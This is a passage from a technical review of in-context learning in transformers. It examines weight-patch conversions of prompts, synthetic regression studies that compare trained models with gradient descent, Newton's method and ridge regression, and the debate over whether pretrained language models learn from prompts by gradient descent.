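Dherin and colleagues also describe the patches as a kind of gradient descent. Suppose that the context arrives one token at a time, and that we work out the patch for the same query after each token. Going from i tokens to i + 1 changes the patch by

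Gᵢ / |A(x)|²  where Gᵢ = W (A(c₁…cᵢ₊₁, x) − A(c₁…cᵢ, x)) A(x)ᵀ

This is a gradient step with learning rate 1/|A(x)|² if the loss is

Lᵢ(W) = −trace(GᵢᵀW)

The trace here multiplies each entry of Gᵢ by the matching entry of W and adds the results, so the gradient of the loss is −Gᵢ. If a single token had changed Egypt's vector from (1, 0) to (1, 1), Gᵢ would be (0, 0; 1, 0). The loss would be minus the lower-left entry of W, so gradient descent would increase that entry by 1.

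This loss has no minimum, differs for every token, and is defined by the step it is supposed to explain. Dherin and colleagues grant that any sequence of additive updates can be written as gradient descent in this way, which means that even random changes to the weights would qualify. The loss in von Oswald's construction, by contrast, measured the error on the demonstrations.

The sequence of updates isn't unique either. Dherin and colleagues give a second version, which absorbs the tokens one by one from the front of the prompt while the rest stay in the context. In this version, the changes multiply instead of adding up. The model's computation and final output are the same in both versions, but the intermediate weights are different, so neither sequence can be treated as the updates the model really went through.

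Goldwaser and colleagues maintain that the updates are more than algebraic rearrangements because they are gradient steps on a loss of this trace form. That argument is weak if every update can be written as such a step. In their version, the step for an early token also depends on MLP activations computed with the entire context. For Gemma, the learning rate for the scale factors must also be fixed at a value known only at the end, or the steps would not add up to the right patch. A model reading the prompt from left to right could not take such steps as it went along. In their list of limitations, they are more cautious and say that being able to compress context into weights does not imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

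A further objection is that the theorem needs nothing that resembles learning. The proof doesn't assume that W has been trained, so it also holds for random weights, and the prompt can be nonsense. A recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time and keeps a running summary, can replace attention, as can anything else that lets the context affect a vector. One of Goldwaser and colleagues' prompts asked for exactly 20 words on the meaning of life without the letter e. The original model ignored the constraint, and the patched model, with a weight update in place of the instruction, reproduced that output as faithfully as in the other tests.

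Two of the extensions make the objection stronger. In Innocenti and Achour's formula, the patched block receives only the query, even when it has to reproduce the output at the position of a demonstration. The patch then includes the difference between the two tokens as well as the effect of the context. By the same algebra, a patch could make a block that receives "Egypt" respond as if it had received "Tokyo", although swapping one word for another isn't learning. In models such as GPT-J, the MLP runs alongside attention instead of after it, so it receives nothing from the attention layer in its own block. Goldwaser and colleagues can still put the whole effect of that attention layer into the MLP's weights. In such a block, the patch can't describe how the MLP responds to the context, because the MLP's output is the same with or without the context.

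Dherin and colleagues answer the charge that their result is mere algebra with an experiment. They trained a one-block transformer on linear regression and computed its patch after each new demonstration. They also fine-tuned the MLP's first matrix on the same demonstrations, one at a time. The error on the query fell in a similar way in both cases, and the patches and the fine-tuning updates pointed in similar directions.

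By the theorem, the patched model's error equals that of the original model reading the demonstrations, so it falls whenever in-context learning works. The similar fall in error is therefore less informative than it looks. The similar directions are better evidence, because the theorem doesn't imply them. They indicate that, in this small model, the weight change equivalent to reading an example points in roughly the same direction as the change from training on it. But the model was a single block trained for regression with two-number inputs, so we can infer little from it about a language model that reads about countries and capitals.

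Their other experiment replaced attention with a recurrent network of comparable size. With attention, the change that each further demonstration made to the patch shrank towards zero. With the recurrent network it did not, and Dherin and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why such networks are worse at in-context learning. The theorem can therefore hold for two architectures whose patches behave very differently, so the patches may be useful for comparing architectures.

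However, attention would tend to produce shrinking changes even without any learning. Softmax attention weights add up to one, so if a head spreads its attention evenly over 99 demonstrations, adding the hundredth can change the mixture by only about one part in a hundred. The patch depends on that mixture, so we would expect it to converge through averaging, whether or not the model is learning.

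### One patch for many queries

A patch has little practical use if a developer has to recompute it for every token. A fixed patch would be more like a trained weight, since the developer could compute it once, delete the prompt and use the changed model on any query.

For linear attention, an exact version exists. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, start from the sum of outer products by which linear attention multiplies every query vector. Call the prompt's part of this sum B. If B becomes a permanent part of the layer, the output for a query vector q is

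(B + Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q

where the sum now runs only over the tokens that are still in the context. Since the prompt's keys and values don't depend on the query, a developer can run the prompt once and save one B per layer, with small corrections for token positions and for any normalising factor.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a 12-layer linear transformer with strings of letters. Five letters were triggers, and whatever letter followed a trigger the first time had to follow it every time after that. The model was right 99.95% of the time with a prompt that showed the pairings and 2.23% of the time without it. With the prompt deleted and the B matrices in place, its accuracy was again 99.95%.

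The linear model with B meets the first criterion exactly. But B is a new component, and changing the attention layer's existing matrices generally can't produce the same effect. If the remaining input is zero, a linear attention layer outputs zero whatever its key and value matrices are, while the prompt's contribution is usually not zero. Dherin and colleagues cite this argument as a proof that exact conversion is impossible in standard architectures. Chen and colleagues claim only that they found no workable way to do it for linear attention, and they allow that special cases may exist. They also point out that adding B amounts to starting a recurrent network in a different initial state. B is a saved sum of the prompt's keys and values, so it is a condensed form of the prompt.

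The exact method does not work with softmax, so Chen and colleagues approximated it for GPT-2. Removing the prompt changed the model's output scores by 16.56%, and adding the converted matrices reduced the discrepancy to 9.17%. In one example, the deleted prompt stated that Bill Gates was born in Seattle. The converted model completed "He is the CEO of" with "Microsoft", while the unconverted model named a European cryptocurrency exchange.

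Dherin and colleagues approximate the patch to the MLP instead. They choose a set of calibration queries, compute the vector aₖ = A(xₖ) and the difference δₖ for each, and look for the one matrix M that makes the total squared error Σₖ |Maₖ − Wδₖ|² as small as possible. They call the result a thought patch. It is an ordinary least-squares problem, with the solution

M = (Σₖ Wδₖaₖᵀ)(Σₖ aₖaₖᵀ)⁻¹

With Egypt, Peru and Kenya as calibration queries, M is (−1/3, 2/3; 1, 0). The patched vectors are (2/3, 1) for Egypt, (2/3, 1) for Peru and (4/3, 2) for Kenya, each off by 1/3 in the first entry. The patch spreads the unavoidable error over all three countries instead of putting it all on Kenya. In a one-block regression model, Dherin and colleagues found that a thought patch based on a few queries overfitted them, but one based on up to 100 queries also came close to the real context's effect on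 new queries.

In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to every layer of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. Besides the matrix M, they computed a thought vector, the average of the differences δₖ. Researchers who steer models by adding vectors to their activations often use such an average, and the least-squares derivation gives a reason for the practice. The contexts were mostly instructions rather than demonstrations, and most tasks had calibration sets of five or ten examples.

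| Task | Original model with the prompt | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three one-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translating Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up values in an invented dictionary of 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

The translation scores measure similarity of meaning, and the others count correct answers. The arithmetic result is slightly inflated because it is the best accuracy over ten rounds of patching on 20 new examples. Still, the numbers in those examples were new, so a single change of weights did work for queries that weren't used to compute it. Mazzawi and colleagues also replaced an instruction to rewrite toxic comments politely with a change of weights. The patched model's output was toxic 6.2% of the time,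 compared with 6.7% when the instruction was in the prompt, but it preserved the meaning of the comments less well.

For capitals, the fixed patch gave about three correct answers for every five that the prompt gave. The instruction asked for the capital of a given country, and the test used countries outside the calibration set. Gemma's performance with the prompt shows that it knew at least 79% of these capitals, so lack of knowledge can't explain the drop, and the fixed patch captured only part of what the instruction did.

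The dictionary task shows that a patch can become much less accurate when queries are reworded. The prompt listed keys and their values, and the calibration queries asked for a value in one of three wordings. When the test queries used three other wordings, accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7% with 32 entries and from 100% to 83.3% with four.

Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and suggest stronger regularisation, which penalises large patches. By their theorem, the least-squares solution is unique only if the calibration vectors span the whole space. If they don't, many patches fit the calibration queries equally well but differ elsewhere, just as the right-hand column of Egypt's patch could contain anything until Peru was added. A reworded question gives the MLP a vector that lies partly in those undetermined directions, which would explain the drop. This method did not find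 a single patch that works for all wordings, but one may still exist. On the first criterion, fixed patches for softmax models range from complete success on simple arithmetic to failure on more than half of the reworded dictionary queries.

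## What transformers trained on synthetic tasks compute

Researchers train small transformers from scratch on prompts from a fully known family of functions to find out what the models learn in practice, rather than what they could compute with suitable weights. They can then work out how various algorithms would answer each prompt and see which algorithm the model resembles.

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for these studies. Each regression prompt has its own random weight vector w of 20 numbers. The prompt lists up to 40 random inputs x, each with its output w · x, and the model has to predict every output from the examples before it. Because w is different in each prompt, the model cannot succeed by memorising functions. A transformer with the GPT-2 architecture came close to the error of least squares, the standard exact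 method for this problem. The same training also worked when decision trees or small neural networks generated the outputs.

Several algorithms can reach a low error, so a low error doesn't identify the algorithm. To tell them apart, we need prompts on which their predictions differ. In the earlier example, with demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, least squares gives 6. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives 5, and one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 gives 3.

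### Matching a model to an algorithm

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, made this comparison systematically for inputs of eight numbers. With fewer than eight examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and algorithms differ in which one they return. By convention, least squares returns the smallest. The predictions of their best model, which had 16 layers, closely matched those of this least-squares solution and were much further from those of a single gradient step or of averaging the most similar examples.

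When the outputs contain noise, the predictor with the lowest expected error no longer fits the examples exactly. It is ridge regression, with a penalty equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the weights. Akyürek and colleagues varied this ratio, and at each value the model was closest to ridge regression with the matching penalty. At a ratio of 1/4, the model's mean squared difference was 0.000033 from that predictor and 0.0015 from least squares.

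The best match also depended on the model's size. On data without noise, a one-layer model was closest to one step of gradient descent, although the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues also kept the demonstrations fixed, collected the model's answers to many new inputs, and fitted one weight vector to all of those answers. For the large model, this vector was very close to the least-squares solution. So in this setting one linear rule describes the answers to every query, which is the first requirement for anything that acts like a weight change.

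To look for such a rule inside the model, they trained small separate networks, called probes, to read a particular quantity from the activations. One target was XᵀY, which for single-number inputs is the sum of each x times its y (10 in the example). The other was the least-squares weight vector, which corrects XᵀY for the size and overlap of the inputs. In a 16-layer model, XᵀY became readable around layer 7 and the weight vector around layer 12, the order in which a regression program would compute them.

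A probe can sometimes succeed by doing the calculation itself, but two checks provide evidence against that here. The probes failed on the input layer, and they did much worse on a transformer whose training prompts all shared one weight vector, which left it nothing to learn from the examples. However, the probes don't show that later layers use the weight vector to make the prediction. Testing that would require changing the vector in the activations and seeing whether the answers change accordingly.

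### When the trained weights match the construction

For a single layer of linear attention, researchers can compare weights directly instead of inferring the algorithm from predictions. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on prompts with ten noise-free examples and compared it with their own construction, which implements one step of gradient descent with a learning rate tuned for the task. On 10,000 new prompts, the two made almost the same predictions and responded almost identically to small changes in the query.

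They then rescaled the trained matrices, which can differ by a constant factor without affecting the output, and averaged them with the constructed ones. The averaged layer had the same error as the other two, whereas averaging the weights of two networks that work differently would normally produce a network that performs badly. Applying the trained layer repeatedly, with a damping factor, also reduced the error just as repeated gradient steps did. This is about as direct as such evidence gets, though the layer had no softmax and no MLP.

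With more layers the match breaks down. Models with two or five layers of linear attention generally did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could reproduce their behaviour with a variant that they call GD++, which also changes the inputs at each step:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x

The columns of X are the inputs in the prompt. The formula shrinks each input most in the directions in which the inputs vary most. If XXᵀ has the values 4 and 1 along two perpendicular directions and γ is 0.1, applying the formula once changes them to 1.44 and 0.81. Gradient descent is slow when these values are very unequal, because a learning rate small enough for the steep direction is too small for the shallow one. Making the values more equal lets the next gradient descent step make more progress.

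GD++ matched the five-layer model only when each layer had its own learning rate and γ. Averaging the model's weights with the constructed ones increased the error when they were rescaled in the simple way that had worked for one layer. The match was also less close in models with softmax and the usual rescaling steps.

Another experiment put x and y into separate tokens, as a language model would receive them. A two-layer attention model matched the error of one gradient step, not two. The first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the neighbouring token shortly before the model's error dropped. Von Oswald and colleagues take this as a sign that the first layer copies each y next to its x and the second does the learning. They could not train the model to do this without softmax in the first layer.

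### Gradient descent or Newton's method?

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deeper transformers learn something considerably faster than gradient descent. Their candidate is Newton's iteration, which improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX (here each row of X is one input):

M ← 2M − MSM  w = MXᵀy

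In the running example, S is 1² + 2² = 5 and Xᵀy is 10. The correct inverse is 0.2, which gives w = 2 and the answer 6. If we start from M = 0.1, the first prediction is 3, the same as after one gradient step, and the two methods then continue as follows:

| Further steps | Gradient descent | Newton's iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 3 | 5.63 | 5.98 |

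Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, while Newton's iteration squares the error, measured as a fraction of the answer, so an error of 1/2 falls to 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256. Newton's iteration is called a second-order method because it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

Fu and colleagues used a 12-layer GPT-2 model and the same regression task as Garg and colleagues. They froze the trained model and fitted a new output layer to the activations after each block to get a prediction at every depth. From the third layer to the ninth, each additional layer improved the prediction about as much as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match the model grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers improved the prediction as much as hundreds of gradient steps.

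Their second test made the problem harder for gradient descent. The inputs had a variance of 100 in half the directions and 1 in the others, and the directions changed from prompt to prompt, so the model could not learn a fixed correction in training. Gradient descent now needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still performed like 21 Newton iterations.

Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can perform k Newton iterations. That construction performs one iteration per layer, but the trained model's middle layers seem to perform three each, so the model can't be following the construction exactly. BFGS, another second-order method, fitted the layers about as well. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method.

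This contradicts von Oswald's results less than it appears to, because GD++ also corrects for curvature, and Fu and colleagues mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent imitates Newton's iteration by approximating the inverse implicitly. The claim that transformers learn in context by gradient descent is well supported for one layer of linear attention. Plain gradient descent does not describe what deeper models compute, even on linear regression, the task for which the theory was built.

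### Recalling a task or inferring a new one

In all of these experiments, every prompt used a new function. The capitals task, by contrast, almost certainly appeared in a language model's training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, made the regression task more like the capitals task by drawing a fixed number of weight vectors in advance and using only those in training. The inputs and the noise were still new for each prompt.

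A model can now succeed in two ways. It can recall the known tasks and ask which of them best explains the demonstrations. The ideal version of this predictor averages the known weight vectors, giving vector wᵢ a share proportional to

exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Or it can ignore the list and infer the weights from the demonstrations by ridge regression. Suppose that the only known tasks are multiplying by 1 and multiplying by 5, and that σ² is 0.25. Given (1, 2) and (2, 4), the first predictor settles on multiplying by 1, the less bad of the two, and answers 3 to the query 3. Ridge regression answers 5.7. On prompts from the known tasks, recall has the lower error, so the training loss always favours it.

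With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like a predictor that recalls those tasks, and they failed on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), more training made the models rely more on recall. Above it, more training brought them closer to ridge regression, even though recall would still have given a lower training loss.

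The threshold roughly doubled each time the inputs doubled in length, from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32. It grew slowly compared with the space of possible tasks, which expands exponentially. Weight decay, which penalises large weights in training, lowered the threshold, while making a small model wider or deeper raised it.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the pattern as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Recall fits the training data better, but a list of thousands of tasks takes more room to store than a general procedure. If N is the amount of training and D the number of tasks, their formula for the log odds of recall over inference is

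η = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

ΔL measures how much lower the average loss is for recall than for the other predictor, and ΔK^β measures how much more complex recall is, estimated by compressing the code and data for each predictor. Early in training the complexity term dominates, and the model infers tasks from the prompt. As N grows, the loss term can overtake it, and the model switches to recall. The predicted output is a mixture of the two predictors, weighted according to η.

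Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on regression, classification, and estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn from a sequence of draws. For each set-up, they fitted only the three constants α, β and γ, without looking at the transformer's weights. Across settings including different model widths and prompt lengths, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression models' predictions, and it did about as well on the other two tasks. Wider MLPs were associated with a smaller penalty on complexity and more recall, consistent with what Raventós and colleagues found as small models got larger.

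The two papers disagree about very long training. According to Raventós and colleagues, a model above the threshold keeps approaching ridge regression. They trained small models four times as long to check, and saw no reversal. In the formula, the switch to recall comes when η reaches zero, which is at

N* = (ΔK^β / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of the two gaps would quadruple the time. Having many tasks would then delay recall for a very long time but not prevent it, and Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards recall in the urn experiments even with many tasks. However, ΔL shrinks when the known tasks are so numerous that both predictors give nearly the same answers, so N* can also grow without limit. The two accounts may be hard to distinguish within any realistic amount of training.

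In classification, the same choice is between in-weight learning, where a model recalls the label of a familiar item, and in-context learning, where it takes the label from an example in the prompt. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) analyses a simplified model with one predictor of each kind and a gate that selects between them.

In recall, the demonstrations only select a rule that is already in the weights, whereas in inference they supply the rule. Only inference fully raises the question of whether a model can take a rule from its context and use it as if it had learned the rule in training.

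### Separate directions for known and new tasks

One model can do both, as Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found by examining the activations. In their simplest experiment, each sequence is a series of rolls of one biased die, and the model has to predict the next roll without knowing which die it is. For each of three known dice, they took the average hidden state late in its sequences and subtracted the average over all dice. The result is a task vector for that die. (Task vectors in language models come from prompts with demonstrations in a similar way.)

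Early in a sequence, it is uncertain which die is being rolled, and the hidden state is close to an average of the three vectors, weighted by the probability of each die given the rolls so far. Suppose there were only two dice, equally likely at the start, one that shows a six half the time and one that shows it a tenth of the time. After two sixes, the first die has a probability of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01), or 96%. The hidden state should lie 96% of the way from the second die's vector to the first's.

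Yan and colleagues also replaced the weights with randomly chosen ones and checked whether the predictions changed to match. The gap between the model's predictions and those of the chosen mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03, where zero means identical distributions. So the model uses these vectors, which the probes for regression weights could not establish.

For new tasks, they trained models on three common tasks, which supplied 90% of the data, and up to thousands of rare ones that shared the rest. With enough rare tasks the models could also handle tasks that were not in the training set. On those prompts, the hidden states lay almost at right angles to the task vectors of the common tasks. Yan and colleagues then subtracted one set of directions or the other and measured how much of the benefit of the context the model lost:

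| Training data | Task vectors subtracted: loss on common tasks | Task vectors subtracted: loss on new tasks | Other directions subtracted: loss on common tasks | Other directions subtracted: loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next token depend on the current one. A loss above 100% means the model did worse than it would have without any context. Subtracting the same number of random directions caused a loss of only 2% to 3%. The second intervention was stronger than a plain deletion because it subtracted more than the whole component.

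These small models do well on the criterion that behaviour must depend on the change. The experiment with the three dice gives more specific evidence than subtracting the directions for new tasks, because choosing the mixture determined which rule the model used. Subtracting the directions disables the inference of new tasks in general, so it doesn't isolate any one rule.

In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the rare tasks shared a fixed part of the data, so adding tasks left less data for each. When they kept the data per task constant, the switch from recall to inference disappeared over the range they could test. Having too little data to memorise each task seems to have mattered more in their models than the number of tasks.

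### From synthetic prompts to text

In these experiments, researchers can identify which algorithm a model approximates, and sometimes in which layers, because they wrote the process that generated the data. Nobody has a comparable description of how a language model's training text was generated. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks, so we can't tell which side of their threshold a language model falls on.

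Text also breaks an assumption that most of the regression studies share, which is that the examples in a prompt are independent of one another. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out what happens to linear attention when neighbouring inputs resemble each other but the query is independent. A prompt with ℓ examples then performs like a shorter one with

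ℓ_eff = ℓ(1 + ρ) / (k₂ + ρ)

independent examples, where ρ is the variance of the noise and k₂ measures the correlation, starting from 1 when there is none. With ρ = 1 and k₂ = 3, 40 examples are worth 20. If the query also resembles the preceding examples, as the next sentence of a text usually does, the error falls, and it falls much further with softmax than with linear attention. The cleanest results on gradient descent are for linear attention with independent examples, so they leave out a difference between the two kinds of attention that is likely to matter for text.

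Task vectors also have limits. Yan and colleagues hid a string of balanced brackets among random tokens, so that the next bracket could depend on one arbitrarily far back. The hidden states did not cluster around one vector per task, and the number of brackets still open left 58% to 84% of their variance unexplained. The model tracked the whole sequence of brackets so far. Natural language also has long-range dependencies, and it is an open question which kinds of text allow a compact summary of the task. Yan and colleagues found a geometry like that of their small models in pretrained language models, but there they observed the activations without intervening on them.

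## Whether pretrained language models learn from prompts by gradient descent

The models in those regression studies were trained only on prompts full of worked examples. GPT and its successors were trained on ordinary text, which rarely looks like that, yet they can use demonstrations too. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest claim about how they do it. It describes a pretrained GPT as a "meta-optimizer" that computes "meta-gradients" from the demonstrations as it reads and applies these gradients to itself through attention. In-context learning would then be a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the stored weights unchanged.

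Dai and colleagues start from the dual form of a linear layer. They leave out softmax, so that each attention head multiplies the query vector by a sum of outer products, and they treat the demonstrations' part of that sum as a weight update. They call the values meta-gradients because they occupy the place that error signals have in the dual form. The algebra doesn't require the values to measure errors, however, so the claim that pretrained models learn from prompts by gradient descent depends on their experiments.

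### Four comparisons with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six classification datasets. SST2, for example, contains positive and negative sentences from film reviews, and AGNews contains news articles on four topics. They tested each model without demonstrations, with up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. To make fine-tuning resemble reading the prompt as closely as possible, they changed only the key and value matrices and took one step per example, in the order of the prompt.

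They then compared the prompted model with the fine-tuned one in four ways:

- Recall takes the test examples that fine-tuning corrected, and counts how many of them the demonstrations also corrected.
- Output similarity compares how demonstrations and fine-tuning change each attention layer's output at the last token. It is a cosine, which is 1 if two changes have the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.
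- Attention similarity is the cosine between the two models' attention scores, before softmax, for the tokens of the query.
- Rank correlation compares the order in which the two models favour the demonstration tokens. The fine-tuned model has no demonstrations to attend to, so its ranking comes from dot products with query vectors recorded during its training.

| Measure (average over six datasets) | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
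|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Output similarity | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Attention similarity | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random attention |

The recall scores are less impressive than they look. On SST2, demonstrations raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 92.7%. They must therefore have corrected at least three-quarters of its errors, and those corrections would have overlapped heavily with any other method's. Fine-tuning raised accuracy only to 73.9%. If reading the prompt were equivalent to this fine-tuning, the two accuracies should be about the same.

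Dai and colleagues also used the theory to modify attention. Gradient descent often works better with momentum, a running average of earlier steps, so they added a running average of earlier value vectors to attention. In models with 350 million weights, average accuracy on six in-context tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. They count this as further support for the theory, but they also mention that the average gives more influence to recent tokens, which was already known to help language models. The gain may therefore come from the emphasis on recent tokens and have nothing to do with gradient descent.

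### Untrained models get similar scores

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) recomputes the output and attention similarities for the 1.3B model and finds a flaw in each.

The output measure rescales every vector to length 1 before subtracting, which can give unrelated changes a positive cosine. Suppose that the output without demonstrations is a vector z of length 1, and that the demonstrations and the fine-tuning add unrelated random vectors r and r′, respectively. Suppose also that r and r′ are perpendicular to z and to each other, and that each has a squared length of 3. The new outputs then have length 2, so the changes after rescaling are (r − z)/2 and (r′ − z)/2. Their cosine is 1/4 because both contain −z/2. Dai and colleagues' averages are below 1/4. Without the rescaling, the average for the 1.3B model dropped from 0.19 to 0.10.

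The attention measure compares the scores themselves, which are partly alike before any fine-tuning because both models start from the same weights. When Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in the scores instead, the average fell from 0.44 to 0.27.

They then added a baseline that Dai and colleagues had left out, a model with random weights. Such a model can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows must have another source. A second baseline kept the trained embeddings (the vectors for tokens) and rescaling steps but had random weights elsewhere. Averaged over the five datasets for which Deutch and colleagues give these baselines, the corrected scores were:

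| Model | Change in attention outputs | Change in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random weights except embeddings and rescaling | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Random weights | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The trained model does no better than the random ones on attention outputs, so that measure gives no evidence that pretraining produces gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues say the same about attention scores, but there the trained model is ahead on average, most clearly on two of the five datasets, so some resemblance to gradient descent may remain.

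They also point out a structural difference between the two processes. When a model reads a prompt, the change in a layer's output depends only on earlier layers. In fine-tuning, a layer's gradient also depends on all the later layers, because it is computed from the error in the final answer. That information isn't available to a layer while the model reads a prompt, because the layers run in order from first to last.

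Deutch and colleagues designed layer-causal gradient descent to remove the difference. It converts each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token, measures the error of that prediction, and updates only that layer. Averaged over all six datasets, this raised the similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 and the similarity of changes in attention scores from 0.27 to 0.34. Both similarities are still low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out side effects of the method, such as its much larger updates.

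Their results apply to one model and mostly to sentiment datasets. Their results also concern only what they call the strong correspondence, in which the demonstrations act like fine-tuning of the language model itself. In von Oswald's construction, the gradient belongs to a small regression model that the transformer represents in its activations. Evidence against the strong correspondence does not rule out this kind of gradient descent.

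### Sensitivity to the order of the demonstrations

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object to both versions. They accept that suitable weights can make a transformer carry out gradient descent, but see little reason to think that pretraining on text produces such weights. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, von Oswald's construction would set more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is weak evidence by itself, because a model that represented x and y in rotated coordinates could do the same calculation with matrices that contain no zeros.

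Their main argument is that in-context learning can't be equivalent to ordinary gradient descent because the two respond differently when the examples are reordered. Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, while a language model's output depends on the order of its demonstrations.

Gradient descent that updates after every example does depend on order. Suppose the demonstrations are (1, 2) and (2, 3), the starting weight is 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. One step on the summed gradients of both examples gives a weight of 0.8 in either order. Steps on one example at a time give 0.72 if (1, 2) comes first and 0.74 if (2, 3) does.

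Shen and colleagues therefore measured how much the order of demonstrations matters in prompting and in fine-tuning. They put eight AGNews demonstrations into ten random orders and measured how much LLaMA-7B's next-token probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more with prompting than with fine-tuning, including fine-tuning with SGD and Adam, which update on small batches. GPT-J and Qwen-7B showed the same pattern.

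Deutch and colleagues reply that training on one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues did, easily removes the objection. Shen and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully settle whether they are right. It trained for 200 passes over the demonstrations, with checks every 20, and the effect of order shrank as training went on. Dai and colleagues made only one pass, when the effect could still have been large.

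### Different answers and different activations

Shen and colleagues also compared the predictions of prompted and fine-tuned models by counting how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two shared for each query. The overlap was smaller than between two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. It remained small when they fine-tuned only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, where a hidden regression model might be. The difference in behaviour was about the same in models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

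However, models fine-tuned with different learning rates and amounts of training also usually overlapped little with one another. Low overlap would therefore be unsurprising even if reading a prompt amounted to some fine-tuning run that nobody had tried. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all the possible sub-models, and they conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

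The difference in how much data prompting and fine-tuning need is harder to reconcile with gradient descent. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on eight examples gave 42% accuracy on AGNews, and reaching 69% took 512 examples. According to Shen and colleagues, prompts achieve comparable accuracy with far fewer demonstrations. They suggest that the model recognises the task and relies on what it learned in pretraining.

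Two of the three returned to the question with newer models. In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) compared the attention outputs of prompted and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion weights. The outputs were fairly similar in the first and last layers but not in the middle ones, where Mishra and colleagues would expect a model to process the demonstrations as a set. By contrast, Dherin and colleagues found that patches and fine-tuning updates pointed in similar directions in a one-block regression model.

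Mishra and colleagues then trained the weights to reproduce the prompt's effect. They recorded the attention outputs that a model had with demonstrations, and adjusted LoRA modules until the model had nearly the same outputs without them. With four examples from SST2, Qwen3-4B had the following accuracy on 500 new ones:

| Method | Accuracy on SST2 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 85.4% |
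| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.2% |
| Matching the prompt's attention outputs | 82.7% |
| Matching, then ordinary fine-tuning | 90.4% |

On this dataset, one small weight change worked nearly as well as the prompt on new queries, but ordinary gradient descent on the same four examples did not find it. The method is less successful elsewhere, and on AGNews no method got above 32%. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) trains models to make later gradient steps affect them more as a prompt would. Such training would hardly be needed if ordinary gradient steps already did that.

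### Recognising a task instead of learning it

The main rival explanation is that demonstrations tell a model which of its known tasks to do. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace this ability to the coherence of ordinary documents. The sentences of a document usually share a topic and a style, so a model that has to predict the next one benefits from working out what they have in common. Demonstrations also have something in common, namely the task, which Xie and colleagues treat as a hidden concept:

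p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

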